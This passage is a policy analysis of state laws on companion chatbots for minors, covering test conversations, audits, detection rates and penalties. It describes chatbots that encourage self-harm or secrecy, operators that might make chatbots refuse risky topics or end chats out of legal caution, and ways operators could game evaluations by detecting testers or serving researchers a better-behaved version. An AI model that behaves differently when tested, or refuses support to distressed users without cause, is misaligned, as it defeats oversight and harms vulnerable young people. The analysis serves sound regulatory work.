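Proving a violation of the ban on putting engagement ahead of safety would probably require internal documents. A transcript can show that a chatbot kept a teenager talking until 2 a.m., but not that the company weakened a safeguard to achieve this. Parents may submit transcripts through the attorney general's public complaints website, but emails between engineers would have to come from an investigation or a lawsuit.

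Whether an investigator catches behaviour that occurs only occasionally depends on how many conversations they test. If a chatbot encourages secrecy in 2% of conversations, 100 test conversations have an 87% chance of catching it. If it does so in one conversation in a million, 100 tests will almost certainly miss it. Testing can therefore prove a violation but not full compliance. If a single bad reply counts as a violation, a determined investigator could probably find one by any large operator, and the attorney general would in effect decide which companies to punish.

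The attorney general could make this more predictable by issuing rules that specify a set of test conversations and a maximum failure rate, as USDA did for Salmonella. The rules might set a stricter limit for suicide instructions than for compliments. The law allows such rules but doesn't require them.

### Connecticut's capability test

Lawyers described Connecticut's 2026 law as a stricter ban. DLA Piper (2026) quoted it as forbidding operators from offering companions to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" encouraging self-harm, violence and other listed harms. Tobey and colleagues repeated this description in September.

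The enacted law contains no such test. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets an operator offer a companion to minors if the operator has "measures, that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviours. The capability wording probably comes from an earlier version of the bill. It still matters because other states could adopt it. AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, contained a similar test.

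Newsom's fear of a total ban was reasonable. A language model has some chance of producing almost any sentence, so nearly every general chatbot is capable of encouraging self-harm, and published tests make this foreseeable. Mondaq's *Take Two AI Bills and Call Me in the Morning* similarly concludes that the Connecticut wording could work as a ban on general-purpose chatbots for minors, because operators can't guarantee that their guardrails will work.

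A capability test would be simple to enforce, since one transcript from an investigator would prove the violation before any child was hurt. But it wouldn't distinguish a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations from one that fails once in ten. An operator that had reduced its failures a thousandfold would still be breaking the law, so it would have little legal reason to reduce them unless it could eliminate them.

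The enacted rule has the opposite weakness, because an operator whose chatbot tells a 14-year-old to hurt herself has still complied if its safeguards met industry standards, which the law doesn't define. An operator might cite a 2025 international standard for online safety. According to CCIA, that standard incorporates practices that most leading companies had already committed to. A court that accepted this benchmark would require little of those companies beyond what they had already promised.

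Connecticut's list of behaviours is more precise than New York's. It includes excessive praise, feigned loneliness when a user wants to leave, and hints that a purchase is necessary to keep the relationship going. The law counts these as manipulation only when they are "intended to extend" the interaction. A tutoring chatbot may therefore praise a student for other reasons, but a prosecutor trying to show that an operator's safeguards against manipulation are inadequate may need evidence of the praise's purpose.

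The law applies when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18, but it doesn't require an age check. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and violations are treated as unfair trade practices.

Connecticut's crisis protocol is stronger than the comparison by Tobey and colleagues suggests. If a user expresses a risk of suicide again after a first referral, the chatbot must refer the user to mental health services in line with "clinical best practices and expertise", a requirement similar to Oregon's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the law doesn't define these practices or the "evidence-based methods" that operators must use to detect the risk.

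### What a cautious operator would do

An operator worried about New York's penalties could exclude minors. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025. An operator that did this would still have to check users' ages before giving adults the full product. It could instead give everyone the restricted version, which would avoid both the age checks and the risk of misjudging someone's age.

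A third option is to admit teenagers but refuse risky topics. If a chatbot comforts 1,000 distressed teenagers but produces a sentence promoting self-harm in one conversation, the operator may owe $25,000 for that sentence, and the other 999 conversations do not count in its favour under the law. The operator can avoid this risk by having the chatbot show a hotline number and end the chat, which still satisfies the referral requirement of the 2025 law.

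Such bans could affect many young people who turn to chatbots for support. A June 2026 study by the research organisation RAND found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. The figure does not show whether the chatbots had helped these young people.

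The law's wording could also discourage good care. In Nepal's tests, the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety after she changed the subject. If the user were a minor, such questions might count as bringing up her emotions unprompted. An operator could argue that they were a direct response to her earlier disclosure, but a cautious operator might prefer that its chatbot not ask.

The memory rule has a similar problem. A chatbot that may not use what a girl said about self-harm on Monday will be less able to recognise a crisis that develops by Friday. New York's law bans using sensitive health information about minors, not storing it, and makes no exception for safety. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes Hochul as saying, inaccurately, that chatbots may no longer "keep" such information. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child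 who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts; the chatbot might not be allowed to warn her. Adam's Law avoids this by exempting safety information.

Other predicted losses are less convincing. The Business Council objected that a tutor couldn't say, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The tutor could still say that the answer is correct, so the student would lose very little. CCIA warned that the ban on encouraging isolation could block basic public health advice. A court is unlikely to penalize a company because its chatbot told a boy with the flu to stay home, although a crude filter might block the advice anyway.

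Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding tools. These are predictions by companies that opposed the law. Researchers could test them after January 1 by asking chatbots the same homework questions from accounts in New York and in another state, and comparing the number of refusals.

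### Free-speech objections

Tech:NYC also says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. Courts would probably treat the twelve items differently. States have the most freedom to restrict sexual material for minors, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state has no general power to keep children from ideas it considers harmful.

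A ban on opinions looks more like the video game law than the Texas law. If a 17-year-old asks which of two poems is better, New York forbids the chatbot to phrase its answer as a personal opinion. The law also requires adults to go through an age check before a chatbot may give them its view of a poem. Courts may be less willing to accept that burden for literary criticism than for pornography.

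New York can argue that a chatbot's claim to love a child is a false statement about a commercial product, and that states have always been able to punish deception. This is a good defence of the bans on pretending to be human or to have feelings, but it doesn't help much with the ban on opinions. The state could also argue that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech, a question the Florida judge in the Setzer case left open.

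Vagueness is a separate problem, because companies that can't tell what a speech law forbids tend to avoid lawful speech too. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." Regulations with worked examples would weaken this objection. If a court struck down one item, the others could survive, because the law lets its parts stand separately.

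Requiring risk assessments instead would still raise First Amendment issues, because a court can treat the requirement as compelling speech, as the Ninth Circuit did in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

### How companies have tried to narrow the bills

Attorney General Letitia James helped write New York's bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project praised it as a bill written "not by the industry it regulates". Trade groups still tried to change it. A comparison of their requests with the final text suggests that they did better on liability than on the restrictions themselves:

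| Request | Made by | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| No private lawsuits | CCIA and The Business Council | Accepted |
| No ban on saying "I", "my" and "me" | The Business Council | Accepted |
| Time to correct violations before penalties | CCIA and The Business Council | Rejected |
| Protection only for children under 13 | CCIA | Rejected |
| An exemption for educational tools | The Business Council | Rejected |
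| No twelve-hour limit on memory | The Business Council | Rejected |

Legislators may have had their own reasons for the changes, but removing the private right to sue matters. The early bill would have let anyone injured by a violation sue. If a user had hurt himself after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The operator would therefore have had to disprove causation, the hardest question in the Raines' case. Under the final law, a family can only complain to the attorney general, whose office has yet to announce a case under the 2025 law.

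McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has helped draft bills in other states while seeking loopholes, and that technology companies have tried to exempt some of their key products. Companies have good reason to focus on exemptions, because an exempt product doesn't have to have a crisis protocol or meet a standard for its replies.

Connecticut's definition of a companion excludes a company that supplies an AI model to another business, to the extent that the supplier doesn't solely determine how the model reaches users. If a small firm builds a romantic companion on Google's model, the firm is responsible for what the companion tells a 15-year-old. This is reasonable insofar as the firm designed the character. But the firm may be unable to correct a fault in the underlying model, and Google, which could correct it, has no duty to do so under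 this clause.

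## Which audits, measures and penalties make process rules work

The table compares process rules and audit schemes from other industries with California's two companion chatbot laws. Gujarat and New York City required audits but no safety plan.

| Case | Who writes the plan | What is measured | Who checks | Who pays the checker | What failure costs | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution-planning laws | Factory | Toxic releases, as reported by the factory | In Massachusetts, a planner certifies the plan; nobody checks that the factory follows it | Factory | In Massachusetts, penalties for having no plan but none for shelving it | Releases about 30% lower, but no difference after six years |
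| Meat and poultry, before the Supreme Beef ruling | Plant | Salmonella in the product | Federal inspectors at every plant | Mainly government | Closure after three failed sets of tests | Salmonella down 10% to 60%, cause uncertain |
| Seafood | Processor | Mostly records and hygiene | FDA, about once a year | Government | Food made without a proper plan is illegal to sell | Better hygiene, no clear effect on plans |
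| Juice | Company | Whether treatment cuts microbes 100,000-fold | FDA | Government | Same as seafood | Roughly 460 to 510 fewer illnesses a year |
| Gujarat, old audits | No plan | Air and water pollution | Auditor the factory chose | Factory | Little, because the regulator distrusted the reports | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat, new audits | No plan | The same, with 20% of readings repeated | Auditor assigned at random | Common fund | Loss of water or power for extreme violations | False passes down 80%, pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |
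| New York City hiring software | No plan | Selection rates by group, with no pass mark | Auditor the employer or vendor chooses | Employer or vendor | $500 to $1,500 per violation, rarely enforced | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |
| EU online platforms | Platform | Mostly procedures | Auditor the platform chooses, then the Commission | Platform pays the auditor | Up to 6% of turnover | Fines for two poor risk assessments; effect on users unknown |
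| SB 243 | Operator | Number of crisis referrals | Nobody routinely | Not applicable | Lawsuits by injured users | No before-and-after study |
| Adam's Law | Operator | Whether policies exist and the operator follows them | Independent auditor, every two years | Operator | Up to $15,000 per affected child | Most new duties start in July 2027 |

Meat and juice companies had to meet numerical standards, and results improved in both industries, although other causes may explain much of the fall in Salmonella. Gujarat's factories also had numerical limits, but they had little effect while factories could choose and pay the people taking the readings. New York City requires an auditor to calculate a number but sets no limit for it. The EU can impose very large fines, but its auditors struggle to judge how much risk to mental health is too much.

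The pollution-planning laws don't fit this pattern. Releases fell even though factories measured their own releases and Massachusetts couldn't punish a factory for not carrying out its plan. The likely explanation is that using fewer chemicals saved money. Reducing users' dependence on a chatbot, however, would usually cost its operator money.

The table may exaggerate the value of measurement, because researchers can detect an improvement only where somebody keeps good figures. The last column would look the same even if SB 243 had prevented deaths in 2026.

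### When companies follow their own plans

Three studies help explain why some companies act on their plans and others only file them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They looked at which facilities improved after committing to self-policing under a federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations.

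Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

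The result about threats is hard to apply to chatbots because facilities that came forward without being threatened may have been better run to begin with, and because a crisis protocol is compulsory for every operator. The results about surveillance and past behaviour are more useful, and suggest that a state should most closely check the work of operators that have already broken their promises. For AI systems with known problems, Coglianese and Crum similarly suggest more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or even advance approval of the company's plan.

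Customers can do some of the monitoring. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that companies in China certified to international management standards chose how far to comply based partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, and what penalties they expected customers to impose. A 15-year-old can't inspect Character.AI the way a large manufacturer can inspect its supplier, so a certificate for chatbot safety would need some other check.

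Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied what happens inside a company after head office adopts a safety system. They visited 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They interviewed 151 managers and workers at the mines and 12 people in corporate management.

Minerals Inc had invested heavily in safety and required all its mines to meet the same standards and undergo the same internal audits. Gunningham and Sinclair ranked five of them using injury figures and audit scores from the previous five years, and the worst mine performed twice as badly as the best. Coal Company's head office had only recently begun to impose common standards, and one of its corporate leaders admitted, "I do not have a head for safety management systems". Gunningham and Sinclair found a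 similar gap among eight Coal Company mines.

At one mine, workers had to list the hazards on a safety card at the start of each shift and before each new job. Miners readily admitted that they often took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in in advance. An auditor who counted the cards would have found excellent compliance. Coal Company workers also said that managers got angry if they stopped work to complete a card properly.

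Mistrust between workers and managers was the most damaging problem, and it was high at all three low-ranked Minerals Inc mines but at neither of the two high-ranked ones. Much also depended on the deputies, who supervised crews underground. They had usually been miners and didn't want to lose their friends, and some said their own bosses had humiliated them for putting safety before production. Many therefore avoided the safety system or followed it half-heartedly.

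The better mines gave workers a say in safety procedures and answered complaints promptly, even when the answer was no. At one, the manager had shut the whole mine, at great expense, to fix a safety problem.

These findings come from interviews at mines that the researchers selected together with the companies, so they can't establish how much of the gap mistrust caused. The ranking is also unreliable because audit scores partly measure paperwork and workers who feared blame were less likely to report incidents. That underreporting would make a bad mine look safer, so the true gap could be larger.

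Gunningham and Sinclair warn that close surveillance can increase mistrust and encourage empty paperwork, while Short and Toffel found that it helps. They could both be right, because Short and Toffel studied regulators watching companies, whereas most of the resentment in the mines Gunningham and Sinclair studied was about head office watching its own staff. A regulator can avoid adding to that resentment by testing a chatbot's replies, which gives the operator's engineers no extra forms to fill in.

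Like a mining company, a chatbot operator can have a conflict between its safety staff and the people responsible for growth. An auditor could ask how often safety staff had delayed a release or withdrawn a feature, and what happened to those staff afterwards. An operator that has delayed nothing in three years is more likely to be ignoring its safety team than to have an excellent product.

### How many deaths or test conversations a study needs

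Ideally, researchers would judge a chatbot law by whether fewer users die by suicide. This is possible in principle, but suicide is rare, so it requires studying a huge number of users.

The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. Suppose researchers compare users protected by a new law with similar users who aren't, and want to detect a 10% fall. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the yearly suicide rates in the two groups, the number of user-years needed in each group is approximately:

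*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

A user-year is one person followed for one year. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The rates are 0.00014 and 0.000126, so:

*n* = 7.84 × 0.000266 ÷ 0.000014² ≈ 10.6 million user-years

In a study of that size, about 1,490 people would die in one group and 1,340 in the other. Even if all of Oregon's roughly 4.3 million residents used a companion chatbot, the state would need about two and a half years to reach that total. OpenAI has enough users for such a study, but it seldom learns when one of them has died.

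The calculation also assumes that the groups differ only in the law that applies to them, that researchers hear about every death, and that one death doesn't make another more likely. None of these assumptions is quite true. A 10% fall may be optimistic. If chatbots contribute to 2% of their users' suicides, a law that prevented all of those deaths would reduce suicides among users by only 2%.

Testing what the chatbot says is much easier. Suppose one version of a chatbot fails to refer a suicidal user to help in 10% of test conversations, and a newer version fails in 5%. For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes:

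*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 conversations with each version. The same formulas give the other figures here:

| Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Suicides fall by 2% | 277 million user-years |
| Suicides fall by 10% | 10.6 million user-years |
| Suicides fall by half | 336,000 user-years |
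| Missed referrals fall from 10% to 5% | 430 conversations |
| Missed referrals fall from 2% to 1% | 2,300 conversations |

Most published tests are too small to detect small differences between products. Nepal and colleagues held 150 conversations with each chatbot, which would give them only about a 38% chance of distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 5% one. Liao and colleagues had 60 conversations with each product at each stage of crisis. They report that the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23.3% (14 conversations) when users had suicidal thoughts to 10% (6 conversations) when they had a plan. Chance could produce a difference that large about one time in 20. Grok's rise from 65% to 100% is far too large for chance to explain.

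A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures. If a chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a chatbot that passes all 300 tests could still fail one user in 100. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week may be in crisis, and a 1% failure rate would affect 12,000 of them. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

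The tests also have to be independent. Running 30 scripts ten times each produces 300 conversations, but a chatbot that handles a script well once will probably do so again. If results within each script have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 conversations provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the true failure rate could be nearly 4%. A regulator therefore learns more from writing new scripts than from repeating old ones.

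The most useful measure might be an intermediate one, between a chatbot's replies and users' deaths. A crisis service could count how many of the users referred by a chatbot get in touch. If a better-worded referral raised that share from 10% to 15%, a study with about 680 referred users in each group could detect the change. The operator and the crisis service would have to match their records without exposing anyone's identity, and a call doesn't prove that a person is safer. But the count would help show whether a chatbot should repeat a hotline number or ask what is stopping the user from calling.

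### Secret test conversations

Pennsylvania has already used a test conversation to enforce the law. In May 2026, the Shapiro Administration announced that the state had sued Character.AI and was seeking a preliminary injunction to stop its chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals. A state employee had opened an account and talked to a character called Emilie, which allegedly claimed to be a "doctor of psychiatry" licensed in Pennsylvania (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator*).

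The investigator needed no access to company records and didn't have to wait for a patient to be hurt. But a claim to hold a licence is unusually easy to check, because the state issues the licences. To test crisis replies, a regulator would need many conversations and a pass mark, as USDA had for Salmonella. For example, a state could set a maximum rate of 5% for missed referrals, run 300 varied conversations, and fail any chatbot that misses 22 or more referrals. A chatbot with a true rate of 5% would fail about one time in 20, while one with a true rate of 10% would fail about 19 times in 20.

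This wouldn't cost much. If three clinicians each spent ten minutes on every transcript, 300 conversations would take them 150 hours in total. An AI grader could do most of the reading, with clinicians checking a sample. It would be harder to write realistic scripts and replace them often enough that operators can't learn them.

The obvious way for an operator to cheat is to recognise the tester and make its chatbot behave better during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, and a chatbot operator has more clues that a test is under way. For example, the Pennsylvania employee used his state email address, according to News From The States. Future investigators should use ordinary email addresses and phones, and should chat about other things for several weeks before raising suicide. The law should also authorise them to open these test accounts,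 since an operator's terms of service may forbid it.

Operators could fairly object to being tested with secret scripts. A state could answer by publishing the marking criteria and old scripts while keeping the current scripts secret. Operators would then know what a good reply has to do, but not which messages the test will include. They might still train their chatbots to satisfy the criteria mechanically, so the state would have to revise the criteria when clinicians noticed replies that scored well but didn't help users.

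### Auditors that operators don't choose

Secret tests can't show whether an operator rushed its safety work or ignored its own staff. Someone has to read internal documents to find that out. Gujarat's new system provides the best evidence for using auditors that companies neither choose nor pay directly.

California could copy most of this. Operators would pay a fee into a fund, and the attorney general would pick each operator's auditor at random from a qualified list. A second team would repeat a fifth of the test conversations. If the auditor held 1,000 conversations and reported that the chatbot offered help in 98% of them, the second team would expect about 4 failures in its 200. Finding 20 would be strong evidence that something was wrong, but finding 7 would not. Repeat tests therefore catch large falsehoods better than small ones.

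Honest audits would cost operators more. Gujarat's fund paid auditors almost twice the old average fee. The state would also have to amend its laws, since Adam's Law doesn't require auditors to test the chatbot and AB 1405 lets them take money from the companies they audit. There may be too few qualified auditors at first for random assignment to make much difference, especially if the best ones already consult for the operators.

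An operator that can't choose its auditor can still limit what the auditor sees. It could hand over thousands of pages but leave out the important ones, or offer a version of its chatbot prepared for the audit. Auditors should therefore test the product the public uses and pick the records themselves. Adam's Law lets operators forbid copying and restrict note-taking, which makes it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

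A good auditor also notices what the company never tested. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing of the self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night in 2018. With a chatbot, the auditor might notice that every safety test ends after five messages, or that all the simulated teenagers write in perfect English.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

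Detection can be poor even when an operator reports many referrals or a high accuracy figure. An operator's software typically gives each conversation a risk score, and the operator sets the threshold score at which it acts. With a low threshold, the software might catch 95% of users in crisis and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. With a high threshold, the same software might catch 60% and wrongly flag 0.5%. An operator that reports only one of these rates can make that rate look as good as it wants by changing the threshold, so a law should require both rates at the same threshold.

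Colorado's August proposal comes closest to this. But measuring missed cases from real conversations is expensive, because clinicians would need more than 800 hours to spend five minutes on each of 10,000 unflagged users. They might find only seven or eight people in crisis, which is too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the estimate were half, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

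Test conversations with known answers are a cheaper check. A regulator could send the software 400 messages from simulated users in crisis and 400 harmless messages that sound similar, such as a student asking about Hamlet or a nurse asking about her training. The results wouldn't show how the software performs with real users, who are more varied, but every operator would face the same test.

Operators could improve their figures by defining "crisis" narrowly or by counting a user as detected if the software flagged any one of that user's messages over several months. The law would have to set a deadline for detection. It should also require operators to report how the chatbot responded after a detection, because if the Raines are right about the 377 flags, Adam would count as a success in OpenAI's detection rate.

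### Incident reports and researchers' access

The best evaluations in other industries depended on outside records. Bennear could compare factories across states because a federal database was public. Minor and Parrett could estimate the effect of the juice rule because health authorities, not juice companies, recorded the illnesses. Nobody keeps comparable records for companion chatbots.

States could start by asking coroners, hospitals and crisis lines to record when a chatbot seems to have played a part in a death or serious injury. Pennsylvania already takes complaints about chatbots from the public through a website. These reports would miss many cases and include some that the chatbot didn't cause, so they couldn't provide a reliable rate of harm, but they would help investigators choose what to test. If several families reported that a chatbot had discouraged their children from talking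 to them, investigators could write test conversations to check for that behavior.

Operators should report incidents too, but the number of reports would be a poor measure of safety because an operator that looks harder will find more incidents. Better monitoring can similarly raise the releases that factories report, according to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*. An operator could also keep its count low by never asking why an account suddenly became inactive. The state should compare operators' reports with those from coroners and families and investigate the cases that an operator missed.

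Researchers would learn most from real transcripts, but these contain many names, schools and medical details, and removing the names may not hide who wrote them. A secure facility where approved researchers can read transcripts without copying them would reduce this risk but would be expensive. Operators might try to pick friendly researchers or delay the others, so a public body should decide who gets access.

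Much useful research needs no private data. Liao and colleagues used only public interfaces and share their simulated conversations with verified researchers. A law could support such research cheaply by protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. It could also require companion apps to publish version numbers, so that other teams know whether they are testing the same product. An operator could still give a better-behaved version to users it suspects are researchers. Regulators could check for this by running their own secret tests and comparing the results with the researchers' results.

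### Penalties for ignoring one's own plan

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company carries out a costly plan only if the expected penalty for ignoring it exceeds the cost. Suppose an operator's plan includes a safeguard against user dependence that would cost the operator $2 million a year in lost subscriptions. If the state has a 10% chance of discovering that the operator never used the safeguard, the fine must exceed $20 million a year. If regular audits and tests raise that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $4 million is enough.

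Better checks let a state deter violations just as well with smaller fines. Adam's Law allows up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation. If a court counted each child separately, a $20 million fine would require a failure that affected at least 4,000 children, while a $4 million fine would require only 800. New York City had neither large fines nor a serious chance of detection, and few employers published an audit.

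A company can avoid penalties for ignoring its safety plan by promising very little in it. An operator that promises to offer crisis resources "where appropriate" can hardly break that promise. Federal meat inspectors had the same problem with weak hazard plans. The law therefore has to set minimum contents for the plan, and a minimum standard for the chatbot's replies where clinicians broadly agree on one. Penalties for ignoring the plan would then matter most for dependence and other harms that develop slowly, where nobody yet knows what the standard should be.

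Heavy penalties can discourage safety tests, so the law should be more lenient with an operator that finds a problem, reports it and fixes it quickly than with one that never ran the test. It should reserve the largest fines for operators that find a serious problem and do nothing.

The federal programme that Short and Toffel studied offers a similar bargain. An operator could abuse it by reporting only trivial faults, so the state would still need secret tests and access to internal records. Since facilities with poor records were the least likely to keep their commitments, the state should also stop offering reduced penalties to operators that have already broken a commitment.
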